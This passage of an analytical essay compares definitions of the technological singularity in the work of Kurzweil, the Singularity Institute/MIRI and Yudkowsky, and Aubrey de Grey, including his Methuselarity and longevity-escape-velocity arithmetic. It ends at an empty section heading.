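The table also counts only hardware. Kurzweil knows that hardware is not enough. He expects researchers to develop the software by scanning the brain and copying its methods, and he expects human-level machines by 2029. AI Impacts notes that he shows brain research speeding up but does not show that it will be ready in time. His prediction of 2045 therefore depends on a hardware trend, a forecast about neuroscience and a threshold that he chose by judgement.

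### Intelligence as cause or as part of the definition

Kurzweil defines the singularity by the pace and effects of technological change, but uses the level of intelligence to date it. Both the 2001 essay and the opening chapter of the 2005 book treat intelligence mainly as a cause of the singularity. He answers the objection that progress must stop accelerating once people cannot think fast enough to keep up by imagining a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. For them, a year would be like a millennium. Such minds would keep progress accelerating after human brains had become the slowest part of the process. In the essay, he also says that the singularity comes from many interacting technological revolutions, not "from the exponential explosion of computation alone". In the book, these revolutions are genetics, nanotechnology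 (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics, by which he chiefly means artificial intelligence. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) likewise says that a billionfold expansion of intelligence "will result in" a singularity.

Kurzweil's calculation of the date treats intelligence as more than a cause of fast technological change. He rejected the early 2030s because intelligence would not have grown enough by then, not because technology would still be changing too slowly or people's lives would still be recognisable. He also describes the outcome as a merger, in which people add machine intelligence to their own brains until most of their thinking is nonbiological. The jacket summary calls this merging "the essence of the Singularity", though that may be the publisher's wording. In the book itself, he says in one place that the singularity will be the culmination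 of the merger, and in another that it will begin with the epoch in which the merger takes place.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil is best read as expecting intelligence to cause the singularity and also using it to measure when the singularity has arrived. He could do this without noticing any conflict because he expected intelligence, the pace of change and its effect to rise together. But if advances in medicine and manufacturing transformed human life within a few years while nobody's intelligence grew, that would be a singularity by his definition but not by the test he used for the date.

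Some summaries go further and claim that Kurzweil uses the word only for a rapid increase in artificial intelligence, not other technologies. The passage about the early 2030s partly supports this. Another cited passage, about transcending the limits of biological bodies and brains, describes what the singularity will make possible and does not restrict the word. The claim is too strong for the books up to 2005, because it conflicts with his opening definition and his remark about many revolutions. It also misdescribes the intelligence he counts, which belongs to what he calls a "human-machine civilization", not to machines alone.

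It is more accurate for his later statements. In Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he equates the singularity with the growth of intelligence, saying that it is when people multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

The sequel does the same at greater length. On its first page, Kurzweil describes people connecting their brains to "virtual neurons in the cloud", gaining millions of times the computing power that biology gave them, and expanding their intelligence and consciousness almost beyond comprehension. He writes, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." So by 2024 he defines the singularity by intelligence. The superhuman minds are enhanced people, as in Vinge's route of closely connecting a user and a computer, and fast technological change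 now leads up to the singularity.

Kurzweil still predicts human-level machines by 2029 and the singularity around 2045. He also keeps the law of accelerating returns, though his short statement of it now covers only information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He repeats that no rate of change will become infinite, and calls the word "singularity" a metaphor for people's inability to understand so radical a shift with their present intelligence. He does not expect this to trouble those who live through the shift, because he thinks their minds will improve quickly enough for them to adapt.

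Kurzweil now predicts a smaller expansion of intelligence. In 2005 he expected the intelligence created in 2045 to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence, while in 2024 he expected people to extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. His newer figures still do not fit the calculation he used to choose that year. His chart of computing per dollar runs to 2023, and its scale stops at a trillion calculations per second. If that amount doubled every sixteen months, $1,000 would buy about 10²⁰ calculations per second in 2045, a millionth of the 10²⁶ in his original calculation, and would not buy 10²⁶ until the early 2070s.

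## The Singularity Institute, 2000 to 2013: smarter-than-human intelligence

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in July 2000. This small non-profit organisation planned to bring about the singularity, while Kurzweil was working out when it would arrive. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and began holding a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006.

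### The Institute's definition

The Institute took over the cause that Vinge had named and left pace and unpredictability out of its definition. On its web page *What is the Singularity?*, which shares a title with part of Vinge's 1993 essay, it wrote: "The Singularity is the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence." (A blogger reposted the page in November 2010. The Institute probably wrote it in the early 2000s, since it gives the speed of current computer chips as about 2 GHz.)

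The Institute's definition covers any technology that produces a smarter-than-human mind. The Institute listed artificial intelligence, direct brain-computer links, biological augmentation of the brain, genetic engineering, and brain scans detailed enough for a computer to emulate the scanned brain. It also allowed for "something unforeseen".

"One mind significantly beyond the humanly possible level would represent a Singularity", the Institute wrote, even if that mind never improved itself. The Institute expected a runaway, for much the same reason as Good, but treated it as a consequence of the arrival of greater intelligence. It thought this arrival was the key moment because greater intelligence would make the future unlike the past.

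The Singularity Institute drew its evidence for ranking intelligence above speed from human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the DNA of the two species is 98.4 per cent similar. The other 1.6 per cent of three billion base pairs is 48 million pairs, or twelve million bytes at two bits a pair. The Institute concluded that at most twelve million bytes of extra "software" turns a chimpanzee into a human being, so a great leap in intelligence need not require a thousandfold increase in processing power. The arithmetic is right, but the length of the instructions is a poor guide to how hard they are to find, and evolution took about five million years to produce these.

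A mind running a million times faster than a human one would live through a year every 31 seconds. Vinge had called such minds weakly superhuman, but the Institute thought speed "comparatively unimportant" next to better intelligence. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which the Institute kept online after renaming itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains that an emulated brain would at first be faster than a person without being smarter. (The FAQ mistakenly gives 31 years of thinking per second for a million-fold speed-up. The correct figure is eleven and a half days.) At that speed, a team of emulated scientists could do more than two thousand years of thinking in a day, but by the Institute's definition the singularity would not have happened until they made something smarter than themselves.

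"Smarter" is also hard to define. On its older page, the Institute more or less gave up on the question, writing "We don't know because we're not that smart." In the FAQ, it defined a machine with greater-than-human intelligence as one that achieves goals more effectively than people can, in a wider range of environments. This is looser than Good's definition, which required a machine to beat the best person at everything, and it leaves unclear how to classify a machine that is far better than people at some intellectual work and worse at the rest.

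### An event that somebody has to cause

The definition probably suited the Institute mainly because a mind, unlike a trend, has a maker. If the singularity is the creation of a mind, somebody will create it and may do so well or badly, so the Institute could have a job to do. Yudkowsky (2001) described this job at nearly book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that benefit people and do not harm them, and he had in mind systems that might improve far past the human level. He thought that success could do unlimited good and failure unlimited harm.

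Yudkowsky also argued that the first such mind matters most. On his home page he imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse it because he knows he would then kill people, which he does not now want. In the same way, a mind that can rewrite itself precisely will tend to keep the goals it started with. So the goals of the first mind able to improve itself may determine the whole future of intelligence that began on Earth.

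If this argument works, it applies to the first *self-improving* mind, which need not be the first smarter-than-human one. A surgically enhanced person could be smarter than anyone who has ever lived and still not know how to carry out the next operation. The Institute's definition would date the singularity to that person, although the moment that mattered for its work might still be years away. The Institute had expressly said that self-improvement was not the key moment. In practice it probably didn't notice much of a gap, because it planned to build an AI that would surpass human intelligence and start improving itself at nearly the same time.

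The definition did not tie the Institute to Moore's law or to any date. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky published in January 2000, set 2010 as the target for artificial intelligence and explained why 2005 would be better. But these were deadlines for a project, and missing them did not affect the definition. A missed date would be more awkward for Kurzweil, whose dates are supposed to follow from his curves. The *Plan* also argues that artificial intelligence is easier to develop than enhanced human intelligence, the reverse of Vinge's view. The definition allowed for either route, so people who disagreed about which was easier could still share it.

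Yudkowsky knew from the start that other people used the word "singularity" differently. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, he defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works towards it (Yudkowsky, 2000). He was also willing to count as Singularitarians people who meant "a drastic global change brought about by accelerated technological progress". He thought that someone who expected only very fast economic growth, enough to end poverty and hunger, should divide their efforts in about the same way as someone who expected godlike minds. That seems wrong, because a person who expects only fast growth has no reason to spend years on the goals of an artificial mind.

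Yudkowsky wrote that the singularity is "simply the creation of greater-than-human intelligence", but the *Principles* also require Singularitarians to want one that happens to the entire human race. Someone who hoped to become the first superhuman mind and leave everyone else behind would be aiming for a real singularity without being a Singularitarian. So Yudkowsky treated the effect on people as a condition on what one should work for, not as part of the word's meaning.

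### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 Yudkowsky had become less relaxed about the other meanings of "singularity". In *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), he sorted the meanings into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technological change feeds on itself and speeds up, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
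| Event Horizon | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and technology will soon improve on them, making a future that differs in kind | Only a mind at least as smart can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
| Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop | The loop runs away and quickly produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky himself |

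The core claims are compatible. Technology could have been speeding up for centuries, could soon produce better minds, and could then speed up further because of them. But Yudkowsky said that the strong claims tend to contradict each other. His example was a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. This contradicts the strong Event Horizon claim that nobody can make such a forecast. It also contradicts the strong Intelligence Explosion claim, because progress should outpace Moore's law once the designers think at the speed of transistors.

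He did not spell out the conflict between Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion. Nobody can justifiably predict that superhuman minds will rapidly make themselves far more powerful if the future after their creation is *absolutely* unpredictable.

This clash is milder than the other two because the argument for Event Horizon supports a weaker claim than "absolutely" unpredictable. Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. To know where Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. That is true of the moves, but a spectator who barely knows the rules could safely predict that Deep Blue would beat an ordinary club player. If superhuman minds are like this, people could foresee an intelligence explosion in outline but not in detail.

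The strong Intelligence Explosion claim also contains a condition that Good had left out. Yudkowsky compares the feedback to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. That average, k, corresponds to r, the ratio between successive gains that Good's definition did not fix. If k is 0.99, the process dies out after a total of 100 improvements, but if k is 1.01, it never dies out, and the thousandth generation alone contains about 21,000 improvements. Yudkowsky's short essay has no evidence about the size of k, so it specifies the condition for an explosion without showing that the condition is met. The strong claim doesn't imply an infinite value at a finite date either. Yudkowsky expected the process to stop at physical limits, and he did not commit himself to a smooth curve before then.

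The Institute defines the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, an event central to both the Event Horizon and Intelligence Explosion schools. Event Horizon is about how much people can foresee after that event, while Intelligence Explosion deals with the developments it would start. In Accelerating Change, artificial intelligence is one of several thresholds that the curve of technological progress crosses. None of the three schools' core claims requires that people come to depend on the new technology.

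Yudkowsky criticized people who mash the schools into what he called "Singularity paste". His only stated reason was that "Clear thinking requires making distinctions", but combining the schools can also lead people to misuse evidence. A supporter might defend an intelligence explosion with a graph of chip prices, which is evidence for a different claim, and a critic might think that refuting the graph refutes the explosion.

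Yudkowsky had less patience with a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", which he attributed to someone who has read a blog post about a newspaper article and thinks that a bunch of crazy nerds expect some huge unspecified thing to happen. He also dismissed definitions that come without an argument, writing that a school of thought needs "an internal structure of argument, not just a definition". An old Extropian FAQ had defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow down. This is the halfway point of an S-curve, so the definition is at least precise and gives a date, which an exponential curve cannot do. Yudkowsky asked what made that point interesting, apart from its definition.

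This test is reasonable for a theory, though a bit harsh for a definition. The Institute's one-sentence definition would fail it on its own, but passes because Good and Vinge had argued that a great deal follows from the creation of a smarter-than-human mind. Anyone who defines the singularity by some other change, such as dependence on technology, likewise has to show that something of interest follows from it.

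The scheme works better for classifying claims than people. A reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, a later explanation of the three schools on Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong, pointed out that many versions of the singularity seem to be hybrids. Artificial intelligence is central to Kurzweil's account, and some of his remarks on prediction are close to Vinge's. Vinge had retreated from the strong claim of his school by 1998. Yudkowsky credited Vinge with coining the word, but Ulam had used it in print 25 years before Vinge's magazine piece.

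### How the Institute gave up the word

The Institute also combined its definition with a claim about prediction. On the page where it defined the singularity as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence, it said that "the basic definition" points out that our ability to extrapolate breaks down there, but the definition contains no such claim. IEET reported that the organisers of the 2009 Summit, where de Grey and Kurzweil both spoke, described the singularity as "an 'event horizon' in the predictability of human technological development". They added that it would follow strong AI or the enhancement of human intelligence, so they treated what the Institute had defined as the singularity as its cause.

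The institute's research papers were no more consistent in how they defined the term. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins its abstract with Good's intelligence explosion and then states that later authors called it the singularity. For this it cites Kurzweil and Vinge, the leading figures of the other two schools.

Outsiders were even more likely to confuse the definitions. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that an earlier conversation with Yudkowsky, in 2008, went badly. The interviewer had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

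Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director in 2011, thought mistakes like this were losing it support. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, described a possible supporter who sent the Institute's short summary to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher apparently saw the word "Singularity", read no further, and sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary did not mention accelerating change, and Muehlhauser described the Institute's own researchers as mostly "Moore's Law agnostics". He blamed the success of Kurzweil's 2005 book, after which most people took the word to mean accelerating change. A friend in Britain had stopped using the word to talk about the risks of AI, because people there found that kind of singularity "a bit mental".

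His suggestions for a new name included the Center for AI Safety and the I. J. Good Institute. One commenter defended the old name, arguing that it brought in clever people who were interested in accelerating change and already comfortable with strange ideas about the future. Another reported that a prestigious academic had dismissed the Institute purely because of its name. Nobody in the discussion had counted how many people the name attracted or put off.

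The Institute's vocabulary was already changing. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published a survey, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*. They asked whether human-level AI is likely to arrive this century, whether far more intelligent machines would follow, and whether people could control the process. They used Good's term in the title even though the survey was a chapter in Eden and colleagues' volume on singularity hypotheses. "Intelligence explosion" is less likely than "singularity" to make people think of a graph of chip prices. It is also narrower, since creating a single superhuman mind that never improved itself would be a singularity under the Institute's definition but not an intelligence explosion.

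Muehlhauser also wrote a *Singularity FAQ* for the Institute's website. A reader pointed out that the text used "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion, but its list of forecasts also covered other things. The reader wrote that what Kurzweil predicted for 2045 bore little resemblance to what Yudkowsky expected by 2060. Muehlhauser agreed and said that he had fixed it. The text later became the *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, which opens with Good's 1965 definition. Its list still includes Kurzweil's 2045 and Yudkowsky's 2060, now under the question of when an intelligence explosion will happen.

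Muehlhauser had thought the Institute would almost certainly keep its name for another year, but a sale led it to change sooner. In December 2012 the Singularity Summit was bought by Singularity University, a Bay Area organisation that Kurzweil helped to found in 2008 to teach people about new technologies. The Institute agreed at the same time to give up its name "to avoid brand confusion between the Singularity Institute and Singularity University", as MIRI (2013) announced on 30 January. The announcement also explains the choice of "Machine Intelligence Research Institute". Researchers had said in the Institute's market research that they would feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or "partisan" name, and the new name suited a shift towards technical research. When the new website opened a month later, MIRI described this shift as a move away from "movement-building".

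The official reason was a clash of brands, and the announcement does not mention what "singularity" means, but the brands clashed because the two organisations used the word differently. Joshua Fox (2013), in *The Singularity Wars*, observed that they shared almost nothing but the word. Singularity University was mostly concerned with the next generation of technology, which Yudkowsky called "technoyay". Fox thought this had little to do with the singularity even in Kurzweil's sense, and that if the word now meant technoyay, it was "Time to stop using the word". A commenter objected that helping people to contribute to accelerating change is quite close to what Kurzweil has in mind. The two camps had once been closer, at least on paper. Kurzweil helped to launch the Summit and was listed on the Institute's board for some years, though a commenter who had read the minutes said that Kurzweil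 did not know he was on the board for most of that time.

Yudkowsky drew the same conclusion as Fox. He wrote on his home page that the term had "a much narrower meaning" when he helped to found the Institute, but had since picked up unsavoury connotations. "So forget the word", he wrote. He had said in *The Singularitarian Principles* that he was trying to keep the word clean. The renamed Institute kept its mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which contains the old definition of the singularity without the word "technological".

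LessWrong's editors changed the definition back and forth. The earliest versions in the revision history of the forum's wiki page on the singularity explain all three schools. One editor then deleted more than 4,000 characters and left a single sentence, defining the singularity as the point where self-improving AI becomes dramatically more intelligent than people and the future becomes unpredictable. This was narrower than the Institute's definition had ever been, because it excluded enhanced human beings. The next numbered version restored nearly everything. The wording that LessWrong has kept was in place by February 2021, according to a mirror of the site. It describes the singularity as a term "with a number of different meanings", from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Further down, the editors note that the forum is mostly interested in the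 intelligence explosion.

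## De Grey, 2006 to 2009: technology on which people depend

Aubrey de Grey was an adviser to the Singularity Institute in 2006 but did not use its definition of the singularity. He had worked in artificial intelligence research before he turned to the biology of ageing. In his talk at the Institute's first Singularity Summit, which IEET published as *Aubrey talk on Longevity and the Singularity transcribed* (2007), he described the singularity as "a phase change, if you like, in the rate of progress". He said certain technologies would advance so fast that nobody could foresee what they would be like when they arrived, or what "our relationship to" them would be.

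### "A bit of a coincidence"

De Grey said that people normally define the singularity in this way, although his hosts defined it as the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He called the connection between the two ideas "a bit of a coincidence". He explained that nobody knows how to build a smarter-than-human mind directly, so the people who have thought about it expect to do it through recursive self-improvement, in which a machine understands its own workings well enough to keep upgrading itself. Such a machine would gain abilities far faster than any before it, so the phase change would follow almost at once.

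De Grey was right that the connection between the two ideas rests on a guess about engineering, and that neither idea includes the other. But "coincidence" is not quite the right word, because two things with a common cause do not arrive together by accident. He also described a singularity without machine intelligence. If nobody had invented computers, he said, progress would be slower but would still accelerate, "just with a smaller exponent", and people relying on biology and culture would still reach the singularity.

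That is doubtful if the singularity requires a vertical asymptote, because a small enough exponent removes the asymptote. Progress in a world without computers might then accelerate forever without a singularity in the strict sense.

De Grey was not sure he wanted a singularity. He thought that a "manageable rate of progress", which people could achieve with the brains they evolved, might be best. He supported the Institute's work mainly as a defence, since somebody else might carelessly build a self-improving machine that did not care about people. He added that nobody knew whether a machine could be free to improve itself without being free to become unfriendly.

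### What increases, and how fast

The dependence definition is stricter than the one in the talk, because it requires the increase in technology to be asymptotically rapid. It suits de Grey's essay *The Singularity and the Methuselarity* (2009), which compares the singularity with a threshold he expects in the treatment of ageing. The essay appeared in Renata Bushko's volume *Strategy for the Future of Health*.

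The word "technology" covers much more than computers. When the website Edge asked its contributors in 2009 what would change everything, de Grey named three areas and declined to say which would dominate:

- Artificial intelligence might improve itself repeatedly.
- Molecular "assemblers" might build objects atom by atom. One assembler would be hopelessly slow, but assemblers could also build copies of themselves.
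- Regenerative medicine might give middle-aged people a few extra decades of healthy life, and further improvements would follow.

He expected each area to speed up the others, and thought that any of them could turn out to be "the one".

These areas do not all grow in the way that the definition requires. If every assembler builds one copy of itself in a fixed time, forty rounds of copying turn one machine into about a trillion. This growth is only exponential, and the trillionth assembler is no more sophisticated than the first. De Grey wrote that medical treatments themselves need not improve at an accelerating rate. Only self-improving software has an obvious feedback that could produce infinite growth in a finite time. So although the dependence definition leaves out intelligence, anyone who reads "asymptotically" strictly will probably have to bring it back in as the likely cause.

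De Grey seems to have meant the looser sense, in which progress outruns people's imagination. He also expected the acceleration to end, which rules out any quantity becoming infinite.

### Being affected, relying and being unable to do without

"Depend" could describe two different relationships to a technology. Many people depend on aircraft in the sense that they plan their work and family lives around them, though most could manage if aircraft disappeared. People with type 1 diabetes depend on insulin in the stronger sense that they cannot manage without it. "Depend" is a strange word for nuclear weapons, which affect everybody but which few people rely on in daily life.

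De Grey's talk contains a good example of a technology affecting people before they depend on it. He predicted "pandemonium" as soon as people widely anticipated treatments that would keep them from dying of ageing, long before those treatments existed. In 2006 he thought that the pandemonium could be only ten years away. If affecting people were enough, a technology that nobody had yet built could satisfy the definition.

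His remarks best support the middle sense, in which people rely on a technology whether or not they could live without it. In the Edge answer, people use the new technologies "directly or indirectly" to prevent infections, hurricanes, earthquakes and global warming, and eventually to protect themselves from asteroids and nearby supernovae. Someone can rely on a defence against asteroids without ever thinking about it. The treatments for ageing also fit the strongest sense, because a patient who gave them up would accumulate damage again and eventually die of it. But a definition limited to such cases would leave out much of the technology he discusses.

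De Grey's reasons for including dependence must be inferred. He probably wanted a definition that, unlike one based on intelligence, did not settle in advance which technology would matter most. He also spent much of his time on the social consequences of longer life, and a technology that nobody relies on has few social consequences. The best clue is in his remarks on medicine. He expected treatments to accelerate in "the rate at which they diminish our risk" of dying from ageing, so he measured progress by what they do for patients.

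Dependence takes time to develop, however, which makes an asymptote harder to reach. Doctors have to learn new treatments, companies have to replace equipment, and people have to decide that they trust the result. If each new generation of technology had to go through this, the technology on which people depend could not grow without limit, however fast researchers worked. An asymptotic increase could still happen in technology that people already rely on and that improves without their doing anything new, such as the software that controls an electricity grid.

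### Easy and difficult damage

De Grey regards ageing as the build-up of many kinds of damage in the body's cells and molecules. His programme, SENS, aims to repair this damage periodically while interfering as little as possible with the metabolism that causes it. *Bootstrapping Our Way to an Ageless Future*, an extract published by Edge from de Grey and Michael Rae's book *Ending Aging* (2007), explains why the first treatments will not work for ever.

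Some damage is easier to repair than the rest. For example, chemical bonds called cross-links stiffen the arteries, and existing drugs may break some kinds but not others. Suppose doctors treat 60-year-olds, who have 60 years of "easy" damage and 60 years of "difficult" damage. The treatment removes the easy damage and makes them biologically 40. Twenty years later they are biologically 60 again, but with 20 years of easy damage and 80 years of difficult damage, so the same treatment does much less for them.

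De Grey and Rae guess that the second treatment would take off about ten years. Their other figures fit together exactly if difficult damage counts twice as much as easy damage towards biological age, and on that assumption the second treatment takes off slightly less than seven:

| Actual age | Years of easy damage | Years of difficult damage | Biological age before treatment | Biological age after treatment |
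|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 60 | 53.3 |
| 86.7 | 6.7 | 86.7 | 60 | 57.8 |
| 88.9 | 2.2 | 88.9 | 60 | 59.3 |

Each treatment gains a third as much time as the one before, and the gains add up to 30 years. At 90, the difficult damage alone gives a person a biological age of 60, and the treatment can no longer bring them below that. If doctors kept removing the easy damage as it appeared, patients would reach a biological age of 90 at 135, 45 years later than without treatment. De Grey and Rae expect treatments that never improve to add 30 to 50 years.

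But researchers would have had twenty years to improve the treatments by the time the patients first came back. De Grey and Rae contrast this with mice. If researchers extended the remaining life of two-year-old mice from one year to three, they would have only two more years to find something better, and the mice would almost certainly die. Doubling a middle-aged person's remaining life is harder than doubling a mouse's, but people live long enough to benefit from the next round of research.

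De Grey and Rae's evidence that twenty years would be enough comes from aviation. For centuries, engineers wrongly thought they were close to powered flight. After the Wright brothers flew, progress was steady: Lindbergh crossed the Atlantic 24 years later, the first jet airliner came 22 years after that, and Concorde another 20 years later. De Grey and Rae conclude that breakthroughs are unpredictable but that refinements of a breakthrough are not. This evidence covers only one industry and a few chosen milestones, and, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the extract, an aircraft's designers understand it far better than doctors understand the body.

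Longevity escape velocity is the rate at which treatments must improve to stay ahead of the difficult damage. De Grey first described it in full in *Escape Velocity* (2004). Fight Aging!'s *Interview With Aubrey de Grey at h+ Magazine* quotes his complaint that people find the idea more ridiculous than adding 30 years of healthy life, although it is "far LESS speculative". Taken literally, this cannot be right, because the first 30 years give researchers time to do the rest, and a whole plan cannot be more likely to succeed than its first step. He presumably meant that the later steps are more likely to succeed once the first has succeeded, which follows from his view of refinements.

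### Why the required rate falls

De Grey calls the point at which medicine reaches longevity escape velocity the Methuselarity, after the long-lived Methuselah of the Bible. In the essay's abstract he says he is christening it, but in the h+ interview he credits the name to "someone". He argues that after this point, the rate of medical improvement that people need falls as they get older.

A simple model shows why. Let a be a person's actual age, and let u be the share of all damage, weighted by its effect on health, that the best treatments cannot yet repair. If doctors remove everything else as it appears, then

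biological age = u·a.

To stay at a biological age of 60, a person of age a needs the unrepaired share, u, to be 60/a. The share must fall from 100 per cent at 60 to 50 per cent at 120 and 25 per cent at 240, so the first halving can take 60 years and the second can take 120. At age a, the share must be falling by a fraction 1/a per year. If it kept falling at that rate, it would halve in about 0.69a years.

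| Actual age | Share of damage that can stay unrepaired | Halving time needed at that age | Biological age if the share halves every 42 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 42 years | 60 |
| 100 | 60% | 69 years | 52 |
| 150 | 40% | 104 years | 34 |
| 200 | 30% | 139 years | 20 |
| 1,000 | 6% | 693 years | close to 0 |

This model is much simpler than the calculations that de Grey was making with the programmer Chris Phoenix, but its starting figure agrees with theirs. *Ending Aging* says that the unrepairable damage must at first be halved roughly every 40 years, with the required rate declining after that. A report in The New Atlantis (2009) from that year's Singularity Summit has de Grey saying that treatments already double in power every 42 years. The reporter probably mistook the rate that de Grey thought necessary for one that researchers had achieved.

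The last column shows what happens if researchers keep up the initial pace instead of easing off. Biological age hardly changes at first and then falls substantially, although the treatments improve at the same percentage rate throughout. De Grey described this effect in his Edge answer, where he said the benefit accelerates even though the technology does not. Researchers can also build up a lead in good decades and use it in bad ones, because only the average rate has to stay above the threshold.

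The name "escape velocity" fits this well. A rocket needs about 11 kilometres per second to escape from the Earth's surface, but only half that speed if it starts four times as far from the Earth's centre. De Grey and Rae prefer the image of someone who jumps off a cliff with a jetpack, pulls out of the dive, and finds climbing easier with height.

The hard part comes before the Methuselarity, while the set of treatments is incomplete. Some kinds of damage can kill by themselves, so, as de Grey said in 2006, we are "only as strong as our weakest link". People treated for everything except the damage that causes heart disease would still die of heart disease. According to The New Atlantis, he thought the worst would be over once average lifespans passed the present maximum of about 120 years.

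The Methuselarity therefore requires slower growth than the singularity. If the power of the treatments is 1/u, it has to grow only linearly, as a/60. Exponential growth is more than enough for that, but too slow for a singularity in the strict sense. De Grey could consistently expect the Methuselarity while doubting that there would ever be a singularity, and in 2006 he called escape velocity much more likely than the singularity.

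The model depends on u continuing to fall towards zero. If some kind of damage is impossible to repair, u cannot approach zero, and biological age eventually starts to rise again. *Somatic mutations impose an entropic upper bound on human lifespan* estimates that median lifespan would be 146 to 194 years, compared with 79 today, if medicine eliminated every cause of ageing except the mutations that build up in the body's cells. This would be a serious problem for de Grey if nobody could ever do anything about the mutations, but the estimate assumes no organ transplants and no treatments that reduce mutations. If it is right, repairing everything else would give researchers another 67 to 115 years to work on the mutations, which is the kind of extra time his argument depends on.

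A bigger difficulty is that no working first generation of treatments exists. In 2006 de Grey gave a 50 per cent chance of reaching escape velocity within 25 or 30 years, which means by 2031 or 2036, provided that the research was well funded for the first ten. He also said that it could easily take 100 years if scientists met new obstacles. *Ending Aging* used 2016 as an illustrative date for "Robust Mouse Rejuvenation", a treatment that would treble the remaining life of middle-aged mice. The executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, writing on dw2blog, is still asking for money for the second phase of experiments with that name.

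Life expectancy is a poor substitute for such evidence. Fight Aging!'s *The Methuselarity* noted in 2009 that it was rising by about one year every five years, a fifth of the required speed. But the rise comes mostly from ordinary medicine and public health, so it does not measure how well damage repair would work. Kurzweil has been more confident than de Grey. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he said in 2024 that diligent people would reach escape velocity by 2029. In 2009 he had claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of 40, which it has not done.

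### Which event would matter more

The Methuselarity could matter more than the singularity if we judge a change by how quickly it reaches the people who depend on it. De Grey estimates that ageing kills about 100,000 people a day. A treatment that keeps a 90-year-old biologically 50 changes how long they can work, whom they live with and what they can plan, whereas a computer a million times faster than today's might make little difference to someone's daily life.

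It would also divide people sharply. The New Atlantis reports de Grey's estimate that the first person to live to 1,000 and the first to reach 150 will be born only about twenty years apart. (The report describes the thousand-year-old as the older of the two, which is impossible because that person would then have reached 150 first.) Someone born slightly too early would gain a few decades, while someone born twenty years later would escape ageing altogether. So medical progress that is smooth, or even slowing, can produce an abrupt jump in human lifespan without anything becoming infinite.

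De Grey thought the gap between the first thousand-year-old and the first million-year-old would be smaller still, perhaps a couple of years. Over such a lifespan, ageing is no longer the main obstacle. To have an even chance of living another million years, a person's total risk of death, including from accidents and violence, would have to stay below about one in 1.4 million a year. De Grey acknowledged that people with so much to lose might become much more afraid of risk.

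This case for the Methuselarity is partly a reconstruction, and some of de Grey's own statements are more modest. In 2006 he called escape velocity "less dramatic" and less unusual than the singularity, because other technologies had gone through something similar. In the h+ interview he said that defeating ageing would be just one event in the progress of technology, "albeit a particularly momentous one". Fight Aging!'s *Radical Life Extension and the Singularity* reports that the futurist Michael Anissimov went further, arguing that life extension has very little to do with the singularity. He is right if the singularity is about intelligence. Under the dependence definition, medicine is at least the right kind of technology, though the Methuselarity is still too slow to qualify.

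A better objection to ranking the Methuselarity first is that people can depend completely on machines they never notice. A computer that manages the power grid, the water supply and the production of medicines may be invisible to the people it serves, but its failure would still be a catastrophe for them. If superintelligent computers designed each new generation of anti-ageing treatments, patients would depend on the computers as much as on the treatments. De Grey supported research on artificial intelligence partly because much smarter computers could solve "the trickier problems" of ageing much faster than people can. The more he relies on this, the harder it is to treat the Methuselarity as a separate event that outranks the singularity.

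His picture also requires the machines to stay friendly. At the 2009 Summit he said that after the Methuselarity nobody would need to upload their mind into a computer, because "Squishy stuff will be fine". That is true only if whatever controls the medicine, and everything else people need, stays friendly. In the Edge answer he allows that the new technologies might "wipe us all out", but calls this unlikely without giving a reason. Three years earlier he had said that the real importance of the singularity lay on its "negative side", and that nobody knew whether friendly machines were possible.

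### When people stop wanting more

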